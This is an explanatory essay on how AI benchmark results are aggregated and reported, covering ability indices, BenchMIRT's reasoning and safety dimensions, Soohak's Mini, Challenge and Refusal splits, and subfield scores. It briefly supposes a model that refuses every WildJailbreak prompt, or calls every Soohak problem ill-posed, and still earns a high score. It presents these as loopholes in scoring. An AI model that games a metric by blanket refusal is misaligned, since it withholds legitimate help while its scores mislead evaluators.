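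The guessing rate is just as easy to over-read. A model that guesses on 59% of the questions it doesn't get right would give wrong answers to about 24% of all questions if its accuracy were 60%, but only 6% if its accuracy were 90%. A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual questions. Readers need to see accuracy and the guessing rate separately, because an average of the two would hide the same difference.

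### The case for a single number

A defender of headline scores could reply that these examples are unusual, since Models A and B came from a made-up table and the guessing rate is one component among many. In practice, a model that is good at mathematics tends to be good at coding and science too. If one general ability drives most of the differences between models, the stronger model will usually lead on every split. When it does, it ranks first under any choice of weights, so whose judgment the weights express matters little in practice. A headline score would also be more reliable than any of its parts, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out.

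Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this idea to work. Their method is the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The slope $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and it depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

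Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a harder benchmark, the same difference in capability could produce a much larger gap in scores.

If the slopes are positive, this formula gives a more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot exactly fit two models whose order changes between benchmarks, such as A and B. The size of the formula's errors therefore tests the general-ability argument.

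Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It explained an average of 71% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.71$) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures come from the same scores used to fit the formula, so they slightly overstate how well it would predict new ones.

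A second check used outside evidence. The research group METR measures how long tasks take people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with such measurements to estimate how their combined capability scale relates to task length, then tested the relation on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but they had results for far fewer models. This is good evidence for a general ability, because the combined scale predicted something that its makers had not built into it.

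Ho and colleagues still call it a simplification to assume that one number captures a model's abilities, and they found some exceptions that followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies had specialized in different things.

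The range of models also matters. The list runs from models of GPT-4's generation, and some weaker ones, up to GPT-5, and across such a range the newer models will score higher on almost any reasonable test. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, 0.2 units corresponds to at most 5 percentage points, which a modest specialty in coding could outweigh. Scores near the top of the current index are also close. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 (interval 147.3 to 156.3) and Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.6 (interval 146.6 to 155.9). The general factor is best at separating generations of models, but buyers usually compare models released around the same time.

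### Whether rankings carry over

One could defend a single benchmark score as a way to rank models without relying on its exact value. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, takes roughly this position, though he is also critical of benchmarks. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists common complaints in the abstract, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but also asks why benchmarks produced so much progress anyway.

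A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models tends to stay the same. The evidence in Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* comes largely from ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

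Hardt's own group found a serious exception to this in language models, so a reader can't safely ignore the 76% and trust the order. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks give contradictory rankings of language models, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much better. Principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of scores, then found one dominant pattern. In the paper's 2025 version, that pattern accounted for 85% of the explained variance across all models and 93% within one model family. The researchers speculate that the smaller patterns reflect how much each model had already been trained on a given kind of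 task.

This also helps explain why the ImageNet results look so consistent. In the ImageNot experiment, every model design was trained on the same data before the test. Commercial language models are trained on different data, most of it secret, so their scores mix general potential with practice on particular tasks. Potential may be the right thing to compare for a company that plans to train a model further on its own material. But most people use a model as it comes, so for them uneven practice is a real difference in what the model can do, and the contradictory rankings are the relevant ones.

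### Two abilities in sixteen benchmarks

BenchMIRT, a method from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, allows a more direct test of the one-number defense, because it does not assume that there is only one ability. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several abilities and lets each item depend on them to different degrees. A standard form with two abilities is

$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(a_{i1}\theta_{j1} + a_{i2}\theta_{j2} - b_i)$$

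where $\theta_{j1}$ and $\theta_{j2}$ are the two abilities of model $j$, and $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ set how much item $i$ depends on each. Suppose one model has abilities of 1 and −1 and another has −1 and 1. On an item of difficulty 0 that draws equally on both abilities, with $a_{i1} = a_{i2} = 1$, each model has a 50% chance. On an item that draws only on the first, the chances are 73% and 27%. A benchmark made up entirely of the first kind of item would give these opposite models the same score.

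Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used results from 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime. The method had no access to these labels, but it found two dominant dimensions that matched reasoning and safety. Repeat analyses found the same two.

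Ai2 then correlated each benchmark's scores with the models' positions on both dimensions. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, and here safer models have lower values on the safety dimension, so a strong negative correlation in the last column means that a benchmark tracks safety.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
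| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Most benchmarks worked as their makers intended, but BBQ and WMDP did not. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. One question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires the model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may come partly from poor reasoning. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, and Ai2 counts it as a success when the model refuses or does not know the answer. Stronger models score lower because they know more, and a weak model can look safe just because it doesn't know the answers.

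A "safety average" that included both BBQ and WMDP would measure very little of safety, despite its name. Better reasoning raises the BBQ score and lowers the WMDP score, so the two effects could largely cancel, and neither benchmark is clearly related to the safety dimension. The BBQ result can also be read another way. Most of the safety benchmarks here are about refusing harmful requests, so the fitted dimension is mainly about refusal. BBQ's near-zero correlation with it could simply mean that avoiding stereotypes is different from refusing to help with crimes.

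An average can also mislead within a single benchmark. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer. A useless model that refused every prompt would still score 89%. Ai2 found that scores on the harmless prompts track reasoning more than safety, which is a good reason to report them separately.

These results only partly support the defense of a single number. All six reasoning benchmarks correlate with one dimension, at between 0.67 and 0.97, even though they cover subjects as different as mathematics and following instructions. This is roughly what someone who believes in general ability would predict. But that dimension is a poor guide to safety, so a reader cannot take a high capability score as a sign that a model will behave well. Ai2 acknowledges that the choice of benchmarks also influenced the outcome. Ten of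 the sixteen tests were safety tests, so safety was likely to appear as a dimension, and a collection with more tests of coding or factual honesty might have produced others.

In Ai2's tests, BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, was right 70% of the time, so BenchMIRT made about 30% fewer mistakes.

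Detailed scores are most useful for predicting the results of a model with uneven abilities, as models A and B show. Someone who knows only A's average of 76% should predict that A will get every item right, and will be correct 76% of the time. Someone who knows A's split scores should predict success on the easy items and failure on the hard ones, and will be correct 88% of the time. For B, the split scores don't improve the predictions, because B is more likely to succeed than fail on both splits.

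The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their likely performance on randomly chosen unseen questions. That makes sense because those questions come in the same mix as the seen ones, so the average already has the right weights. Ai2 also found that a well-chosen 10% of the questions gave nearly the same results as the full set about which models were stronger. Both findings support the use of simple scores, at least for comparisons within one benchmark's mix of questions.

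All the models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, so the same two dimensions and correlations may not describe the models of late 2026.

### Overall order, particular tasks and rare failures

An average can reasonably show which model is better overall on work like the test, provided that the mix of items resembles the user's own work or the lead is large. If the split scores are available, the user can quickly recompute the average under a few other sensible weights. If the order of the models stays the same, the choice of weights did not decide it. The order will often hold in comparisons between model generations, but it may change when the top models have close scores. Models do change places between the splits of Soohak, the mathematics benchmark. With only 20 hard items, even B's 60% would be a rough estimate.

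Averages are much weaker evidence about a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the Intelligence Index, but three points lower on the separate Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis attributes that loss mainly to a 14-point fall on one component test, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, where the new model was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who mainly wanted complete answers of that kind, and upgraded because of the overall gain, would probably have ended up with a worse tool.

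Rare failures are even harder to see, because an average weights them by how often they occur, not by how much damage they do. AutomationBench-AA, another test in the Intelligence Index, has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives for the model to achieve and may have guardrails it must not break. Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the model breaks any guardrail. That is stricter than most scoring rules, but a task also gets zero if it fails because of a software error or if the model achieves none of the objectives, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether a model did nothing or did harm. The whole test makes up 5% of the index, so ten broken guardrails would lower a model's index score by less than a tenth of a point. A business about to connect a model to its payroll should ask for the number of broken guardrails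 and a description of each.

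## Reporting results by split

A separate count of broken guardrails is useful to a business because it isolates one kind of outcome. Splits isolate kinds of items, and what readers can learn from a split depends on how the items in its parts differ. Designers split benchmarks by difficulty, by whether the items are public, by whether they have been altered, by whether their reference answers have been verified, and by whether the questions have an answer.

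### Five ways to divide a benchmark

Difficulty is the most familiar split. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents OlymMATH, a benchmark of 200 olympiad problems collected from printed books and magazines and sorted into 100 easy and 100 hard ones. On the easy half, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.2% and OpenAI's o3-mini 91.4%. On the hard half, they scored 58.4% and 31.2%. The easy results alone make these two models from early 2025 look about equal. The average over both halves (75.3% and 61.3%) shows that Gemini did better, but not that almost all of the difference came from the hard problems.

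The average hid even more in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train five versions of a small model, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The versions trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Yet all five had nearly the same average across levels. These findings are a little hard to reconcile, since a version that does better on the other levels should usually have a higher average too. Still, Chen and colleagues have good reason to recommend that benchmarks report each difficulty level separately.

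Reporting scores separately for public and withheld items helps detect contamination. If a model does much better on FrontierMath's twelve public problems than on private ones of the same difficulty, it may well have seen the public ones. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because a model trained on the test problems may score no higher than one trained on other problems. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on MATH's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both the test. With reinforcement learning, the first scored 74.8% and the second 74.4%. When they instead trained the model to imitate written answers, the copy that had seen the test problems scored 64.2%, while copies that had seen only training problems scored 23.6%, or 42.0% if the training answers included worked solutions.

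So equal scores on public and withheld items do not show that a model's skill extends much further than those items. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems. Its score rose 17.5 percentage points on the most similar test problems and fell 2.5 on the least similar. The gain clearly did not extend to the least similar problems, but the drop is weak evidence that training made the model worse, because each test set had only 80 problems and 2.5 points is two of them.

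Altering the items is another way to look for memorized answers. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote small programs that regenerate a MATH problem with new numbers and compute the new answer. They tested models on 115 original problems and five variants of each. All 33 models did worse on the variants. DeepSeek-R1 solved every original but only 92.5% of the variants. On the originals, GPT-4o scored 83.5% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 82.6%, a difference of one problem. On the variants, they scored 76.7% and 67.7%, a difference of nine points.

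Memorization is one explanation for the drop, but new numbers can also make a problem harder. For example, one original problem has a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24 and a hypotenuse of exactly 26, while a variant has legs of 16 and 10 and a hypotenuse of about 18.87. Hong and colleagues tried to hold difficulty constant and found no significant rise in computational errors, so messier arithmetic probably explains only a small part of the drop.

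A split between verified and doubtful items separates results by the quality of the items rather than the kind of task. Suppose that 30 of 100 reference answers are wrong, roughly the rate that researchers found in the biology and chemistry parts of Humanity's Last Exam. A model that solves every problem correctly will score 70% overall, with 100% on the sound items and zero on the faulty ones. A model that scores well on the faulty items may have seen the answer key, because it is hard to reach someone else's wrong answer by reasoning. Zhai and colleagues have since produced HLE-Verified, a checked version of the exam. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems that AI systems reworded from papers, uses the mathematics items from that version as a comparison set.

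Evaluators can also split the grade by criterion instead of splitting the items into groups. For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), a test on ten unpublished research problems, about 30 referees scored AI-written proofs separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. From a single grade, readers could not distinguish a correct proof that fails to credit its sources from a well-credited proof with a small gap.

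Finally, a benchmark can separate well-posed questions from ill-posed ones, which contain a contradiction, lack a necessary assumption or have more than one answer. Soohak does this and also splits its well-posed problems by difficulty.

### How Soohak's problems reached their splits

Son and colleagues collected 1,141 new problems between August and December 2025, for a South Korean government contest between AI developers. They report results for three splits:

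| Split | Items | How items got in |
|---|---|---|
| Soohak-Mini | 702 | Small or mid-size open-weight models failed them |
| Challenge | 340 | Large open-weight models failed 228 of them; the team bought the other 112 |
| Refusal | 99 | Reviewers had rejected them as ill-posed |

Most problems came through a submission system with three gates, each of which required a group of models to fail the problem. The first gate used small models such as Qwen3-8B, the second used mid-size models such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, and the third used three large models: gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Problems that passed only the first one or two gates went into Mini, and those that passed all three went into Challenge. Payment depended on the split and ranged from $36 to $3,623 per problem, so authors had a strong reason to write problems that the large models would fail.

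Mini is mostly contest and undergraduate mathematics. Authors often took the central trick of an existing contest problem and changed the setting. One item asks for $f(1)$, where $f$ is a polynomial such that

$$f(x+1) = 2f(x) - 5x \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(f(x)) = 25x + 30.$$

If $f$ had degree two or more, the leading coefficient on the left of the first equation would have to equal twice itself, which is impossible. So $f(x) = ax + b$. Matching coefficients gives $a = 5$ and $b = 5$, which the second equation confirms, and the answer is 10. Someone who has trained for contests will recognize the method quickly.

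A Challenge problem often took its author a day or more to write. Some authors used questions they had recently been thinking about, where specialists could work out the key step but nobody had published it as a theorem. Others combined ideas from several specialized papers, because models had become better at finding and using a single paper. The 112 purchased problems came from ScienceBench, a platform where mathematicians write exercises for AI models, and at least one model had already solved each of them.

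Not every Challenge item is graduate-level and research-adjacent, although Son and colleagues describe the split that way. When they had GPT-5 label the problems by type, it classed 77 Challenge items as olympiad-style and 69 as undergraduate, together 43% of the split. They explain that the labels reflect a problem's style and background, while the gates depend on whether models fail it. That is a fair explanation, but it means a hard contest problem and a question from current research can count equally toward the same score.

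The Refusal items came from submissions that reviewers rejected. A model gets credit only if it points out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It gets none for a confident numerical answer, or for declining without addressing the mathematics.

### Three splits with three leaders

Son and colleagues gave eleven models three attempts at every item. All figures in the table are percentages.

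| Model | Mini avg@3 | Mini pass@3 | Challenge avg@3 | Challenge pass@3 | Refusal avg@3 | Refusal pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.7 | 80.6 | **30.4** | **44.1** | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | **72.2** | **81.5** | 26.4 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 67.1 | 78.5 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 70.7 | 77.9 | 18.4 | 30.9 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.4 | 68.8 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 43.1 | 50.5 |
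| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 51.4 | 61.4 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 40.9 | 51.6 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| Kimi-2.5 (open-weight) | 66.1 | 74.9 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 61.0 | 75.2 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 63.1 | 71.1 | 9.6 | 18.2 | **49.5** | **73.7** |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 56.2 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

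GPT-5 leads on Mini, Gemini-3-Pro on Challenge and GLM-5 on Refusal. GPT-5 is only half a point ahead of Gemini-3-Pro on Mini, so the two are practically tied there. The effect of difficulty is clearest for Kimi-2.5, which is six points behind GPT-5 on Mini but has only about half of GPT-5's score on Challenge. On 124 of the 340 Challenge items, every model failed every attempt.

The models rank very differently on Refusal, which tests whether they detect that a problem is broken. GLM-5 does this best, although it scores less than a third as high as Gemini-3-Pro on Challenge. Qwen3-235B almost never does it. A mathematician who wanted help checking whether a conjecture makes sense would want to know this, and could not infer it from the other two splits.

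GLM-5's score depends on the metric. It attempted each of the 99 items three times and found the flaw in 147 of the 297 attempts, or 49%. At least one attempt succeeded on 73 of the items, so its pass@3 is 74%. All three can have succeeded on at most 37 items, because 38 would leave only 33 successes for the other 35 items, each of which needs at least one. A user who gets two confident answers and one warning has no easy way to tell which to believe, so 49% is the more useful figure.

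Most of the models date from the second half of 2025, and later ones would probably do much better on Challenge. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 questions that 49 research mathematicians contributed through ScienceBench that spring. It concludes that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limits as a test of the best models. About a third of Challenge also comes from ScienceBench. Son and colleagues planned to release the dataset in late 2026 and offered to test newer models on request until then.

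### Pooling the splits again

A single average over all 1,141 items gives Mini 61.5% of the weight, Challenge 29.8% and Refusal 8.7%. For Kimi-2.5 the calculation is

$$\frac{702 \times 66.07 + 340 \times 13.87 + 99 \times 29.97}{1141} = 47.4$$

Doing the same for two other open-weight models, and then averaging the three splits with equal weights, gives two different orders:

| Model | All items pooled (avg@3) | Splits weighted equally (avg@3) |
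|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.5 | 47.4 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.7 | 38.7 |

Kimi-2.5 goes from first to last of the three models. Neither order is right. Mini dominates the pooled score largely because its problems were quicker to write, and equal weights make each Refusal item count about seven times as much as a Mini item.

Son and colleagues publish three composite scores, all calculated from pass@3. "Capability" is the mean of Mini and Challenge, "Avg-R" is the mean of all three splits, and "SOOHAK-R" is the mean of Challenge and Refusal. GLM-5 rises from eighth of the eleven models on Capability to third on Avg-R, though the paper's text describes a rise of only three places. Kimi-2.5 drops from fifth to eighth.

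Gemini-3-Pro ranks first on Capability, but GPT-5 overtakes it on Avg-R, 61.3 to 58.4. This change in order depends on the metric as well as the weights. If avg@3 replaced pass@3, Gemini-3-Pro would stay ahead, 47.8 to 47.2.

A composite that includes Refusal can give a high score to a program that solves nothing. Suppose a program answers every problem by saying that it is ill-posed and has no answer. If the grader accepted this as a diagnosis, the program would score 100% on Refusal and zero on the other splits. Its SOOHAK-R would be 50, higher than that of every tested model except GPT-5, which has 51.3. Reports should therefore give Refusal scores alongside scores on well-posed problems, where a model loses points for calling a problem ill-posed.

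### More computation helps one split

Son and colleagues also tested whether models improve when they are larger or can work for longer. GPT-OSS-120B has adjustable reasoning effort, and the team ran it at two levels and then raised its budget from 16,384 to 81,920 tokens:

| GPT-OSS-120B setting | Mini pass@3 | Challenge pass@3 | Refusal pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 75.2 | 18.5 | 60.6 |
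| Hard effort | 76.8 | 26.5 | 52.5 |
| Hard effort, 81,920 tokens | 80.9 | 29.7 | 55.6 |

The Challenge score rises by 11 points from the first setting to the last, while the model catches five fewer ill-posed problems. Pooled over all items, pass@3 would rise from 57.1% to 63.5%, hiding the decline on ill-posed problems. Five items out of 99 are too few to show that longer reasoning makes a model less careful, but the results give no sign that it makes this model more careful.

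Model size has a similar effect on Challenge. In the standard Qwen3 family, pass@3 on Challenge rises steadily from 2.9% for the smallest model to 15.3% for the one with 32 billion parameters. Refusal scores don't rise consistently with size. From smallest to largest, the same five models score 11%, 5%, 5%, 21% and 28%, but the far larger Qwen3-235B, from a later release, scores 5%. With extra tokens, it scores 9%, a gain of four items. Son and colleagues leave open what determines performance on Refusal. Differences in training seem a likely explanation, since models of similar general strength score so differently on it.

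With the larger budget, GPT-OSS-120B scored 29.7% on Challenge, slightly above GPT-5-Mini's 28.8% at its standard setting. GPT-5-Mini might also gain from a larger budget, so this does not show that the open-weight model is better. But part of the gap between open-weight and closed models in the main table may come from the test setup.

### Items that models had to fail

The gates add another bias. About two thirds of the Challenge items were included because particular open-weight models failed them, and two of those models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, also appear in the results table.

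Suppose two equally good models, X and Y, try 100 candidate problems. Each solves 40, including 20 that both solve. A designer who wants hard problems keeps the 60 that X failed. Y solves 20 of those and scores 33%, while X scores zero because the designer kept only problems it had failed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are in Y's position on Soohak, since the third gate used no closed models. Son and colleagues say they could have used the best closed models at the gate but chose not to so that they could keep more problems.

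The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because models are inconsistent. X may usually solve a problem that it failed once by bad luck. Soohak's figures suggest that this happens often. A problem passed the first gate only if Qwen3-8B failed to solve it, yet Qwen3-8B later solved 61% of Mini in at least one of three attempts. Either many of its failures at the gate were bad luck, or the team ran it there under less favorable conditions.

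Selection also can't explain the whole difference between closed and open-weight models. The paper doesn't name Kimi-2.5 or GLM-5 among the models used at the gates, and they scored only 13.9% and 9.6% on Challenge. The gates cast the most doubt on comparisons among the open-weight models. Kimi-2.5 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 2.6 points, which could easily be because most of the problems were included only if GPT-OSS-120B failed them. Separate scores for the 228 gated and 112 purchased items would help show whether this explains the lead.

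Selection by failure also lets in faulty items. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the problem passes all the gates. Suppose 3% of submissions have wrong answers and only 20% of the sound ones defeat all the models. Then the share of faulty problems among those admitted is

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.20} \approx 13\%$$

which is more than four times the original rate. Son and colleagues took precautions against this. Two reviewers compared the models' solutions with the authors' and queried disagreements, and the team corrected 87 items in this way. An outside organization later examined a random sample of the collection and flagged about 5% of the items, not all of them wrongly keyed, and the team dealt with those as well. From this Son and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of all items have substantive errors. That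 seems a reasonable bound for the collection, but most of the collection is Mini. The rate in Challenge could be higher, and some of the 124 problems that no model solved may be faulty.

### Researchers and contest-trained students

If Challenge measured research ability, we would expect researchers to do well on it. Son and colleagues recruited five teams of five people and gave them 79 problems, 30 of them from Challenge. The teams had about four and a half hours and could use any tools except AI. Four teams were mainly students with backgrounds in mathematics or programming contests, and the fifth was made up of people with PhDs in mathematics or computer science.

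The best team, a group of mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, divided up the work, checked one another's answers and solved 30 of the 38 problems they tried. A second undergraduate team, which included two olympiad gold medalists, solved 25 of the 44 it tried. The researchers scored lower than both. Together, the five teams solved 50.6% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. Gemini-3-Pro was the only model to beat that combined total, solving 60.8% with one attempt at each problem.

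This counts against reading the score as a measure of research ability, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark mainly rewards contest-style reasoning under time pressure. They attribute the researchers' result to a "task-format mismatch" rather than a lack of ability. A short session favors people trained to find solutions quickly, and a wide range of topics gives specialists little chance to use what they know best.

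The explanation is plausible, because nobody does research at that pace. Four and a half hours for 79 problems is less than three and a half minutes each, or about 17 minutes of one person's time if a team of five splits the work evenly. This defends the researchers' reputation but is little help in defending the benchmark. If the format hides the expertise of people who certainly have it, then success in that format is weak evidence of the same expertise in a model. Models do not face the same time limit, so the mismatch between the format and ordinary research may affect them less, but someone would have to show that.

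The comparison would be more informative if it followed the paper's own advice and reported each split separately. Son and colleagues give each team one accuracy figure for all 79 problems, only 30 of which came from Challenge. The researchers may have done relatively well on those 30 and worse on the rest, or they may have been slower on everything. Separate scores could distinguish these possibilities, although a score based on 30 problems would not be very precise.

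### Choosing the flattering split

Reporting results by split could make over-reading easier, because it gives a developer more scores to choose from. If two models are equally good and the lead on each of three splits is a separate coin toss, each model has a seven in eight chance of leading on at least one split.

Using Soohak's table, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5) could each truthfully claim first place on a split. Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI could also each truthfully claim to have the best open-weight model. Moonshot could cite Kimi-2.5's results on Challenge, and Z.ai could cite GLM-5's on Refusal. OpenAI could cite GPT-OSS-120B's results on Mini, but only under pass@3, where it leads Kimi-2.5 by 75.2% to 74.9%.

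The usual answer is to fix the splits before anyone runs the models and then publish every score. Fixing the splits in advance stops people from searching the results for a group of items on which their model happens to do well. Publishing every score lets readers look up the other splits when a developer quotes only its best one. It would also help if designers named one split and one metric in advance as the main result, as medical researchers name a primary outcome before a trial. A developer that led with a different number would then have to explain why.

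Soohak meets most of this standard. The gates and reviewers sorted the problems before the final evaluation, and the results table includes every split for every model. The composite scores are weaker, because there are three of them and their weights have no particular justification. Releasing the dataset will also make it harder to ensure that every split is reported. Son and colleagues can publish the Refusal score next to the Challenge score as long as they run the tests themselves, but once anyone can download the problems, a developer can run all three splits and report only one.

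## Reporting results by subfield

A score on Soohak's Challenge split still mixes algebraic geometry with number theory. A number theorist deciding whether to use a model would rather see its score on the number theory items alone. Subfield scores also help developers see which subjects a model is weak in. With them, developers can keep their claims closer to the evidence by saying "good at number theory" instead of "good at mathematics".

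Soohak has 1,141 items in 38 subjects, and 680 of the items (60%) belong to algebra and discrete mathematics. Statistics, mathematical logic and functional analysis have one item each, so a model's overall score, however high, is almost no evidence of its ability in statistics.

### Nine subjects and three leaders

Son and colleagues compared 18 models and published results for nine subjects with at least 20 items each:

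| Subject | Items | Leading model | Leader's score (%) | Mean of 18 models (%) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 269 | Gemini-3-Pro | 71.9 | 57.8 | 40.6 |
| Combinatorics | 131 | Gemini-3-Pro | 51.9 | 31.2 | 48.6 |
| Real analysis | 115 | Gemini-3-Pro | 75.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Geometry | 95 | Grok-4.1-Fast | 65.3 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Series and summability | 36 | Grok-4.1-Fast | 80.6 | 69.8 | 52.8 |
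| Linear algebra | 33 | GPT-OSS-120B | 55.6 | 38.7 | 42.4 |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 30 | Gemini-3-Pro | 57.8 | 24.7 | 57.8 |
| Probability | 24 | Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.7 | 45.7 | 55.6 |
| Rings and algebras | 24 | Gemini-3-Pro | 48.6 | 14.6 | 47.2 |

GPT-5 leads on the Mini split but in none of these subjects. Grok-4.1-Fast leads in three of them, but a geometer who saw only the split scores would have no reason to try it, because it trails both GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro on every split.

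Son and colleagues interpret the large gaps in the last column as signs of real differences in subject-specific skill. In convex geometry, though, the gap equals the leader's score, so the worst model must have scored zero. The paper doesn't list the 18 models, but they probably include some of the small Qwen3 models it reports on elsewhere, one of which has only 0.6 billion parameters. A leading commercial model would beat one that small by a wide margin in any subject. The gap between first and second place would be better evidence of specialization, but the paper doesn't give it.

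GPT-OSS-120B scored highest in linear algebra, but its lead may come from the test setup. It ran with its reasoning effort set to hard and a budget of 81,920 tokens, five times the default.

Four more subjects have at least 20 items each but do not appear in the published results: algebraic geometry, group theory, field theory and algebraic topology. Their absence is a pity because many of their combined 222 items probably need graduate-level mathematics.

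The subject labels are also uncertain. GPT-5-mini assigned them after reading each question and its author's keywords. A problem about counting grid points inside a polygon could reasonably go under number theory, combinatorics or convex geometry. When a subject has only 24 items, relabeling three of them can change its score noticeably.

### Hard subjects and hard items

The subject counts add up to 1,141, the size of the whole collection, and the published results use the same counts. Each subject score therefore seems to combine items from Mini, Challenge and Refusal, but Son and colleagues do not report the proportions.

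Suppose a model solves 70% of Mini items and 25% of Challenge items in every subject. It would score 61% in a subject that is four-fifths Mini and 34% in one that is one-fifth Mini. The 27-point difference would come entirely from the mix of items, though it would look like a weakness in the second subject. Rings and algebras, where the average model scores 15%, may be a hard subject for models, or it may just have a lot of Challenge items.

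The mix of splits can't fully explain why the leading model changes between subfields. Grok-4.1-Fast is behind Gemini-3-Pro on all three splits, so if each model's accuracy on a given split were the same in every subject, no mix of the three would put Grok-4.1-Fast ahead. Its lead in geometry must come from real strength in the subject, from luck, or from the particular items.

Educational testers have the same problem when one part of an exam is harder than another. *How Are Subscores Reported?*, a chapter from a guide for test publishers, recommends adjusting scores for difficulty or explicitly warning readers. It also tells the lightly fictionalized story of Daisy, a ten-year-old who was above average in mathematics and outstanding in reading. One test reported each of her scores relative to her own overall level, which made mathematics look like a weakness. Her parents used that one score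 to press the school into giving her support for a learning disability. Similarly, a model can do much worse in geometry than in number theory and still be the best model for geometry.

### The cost in precision

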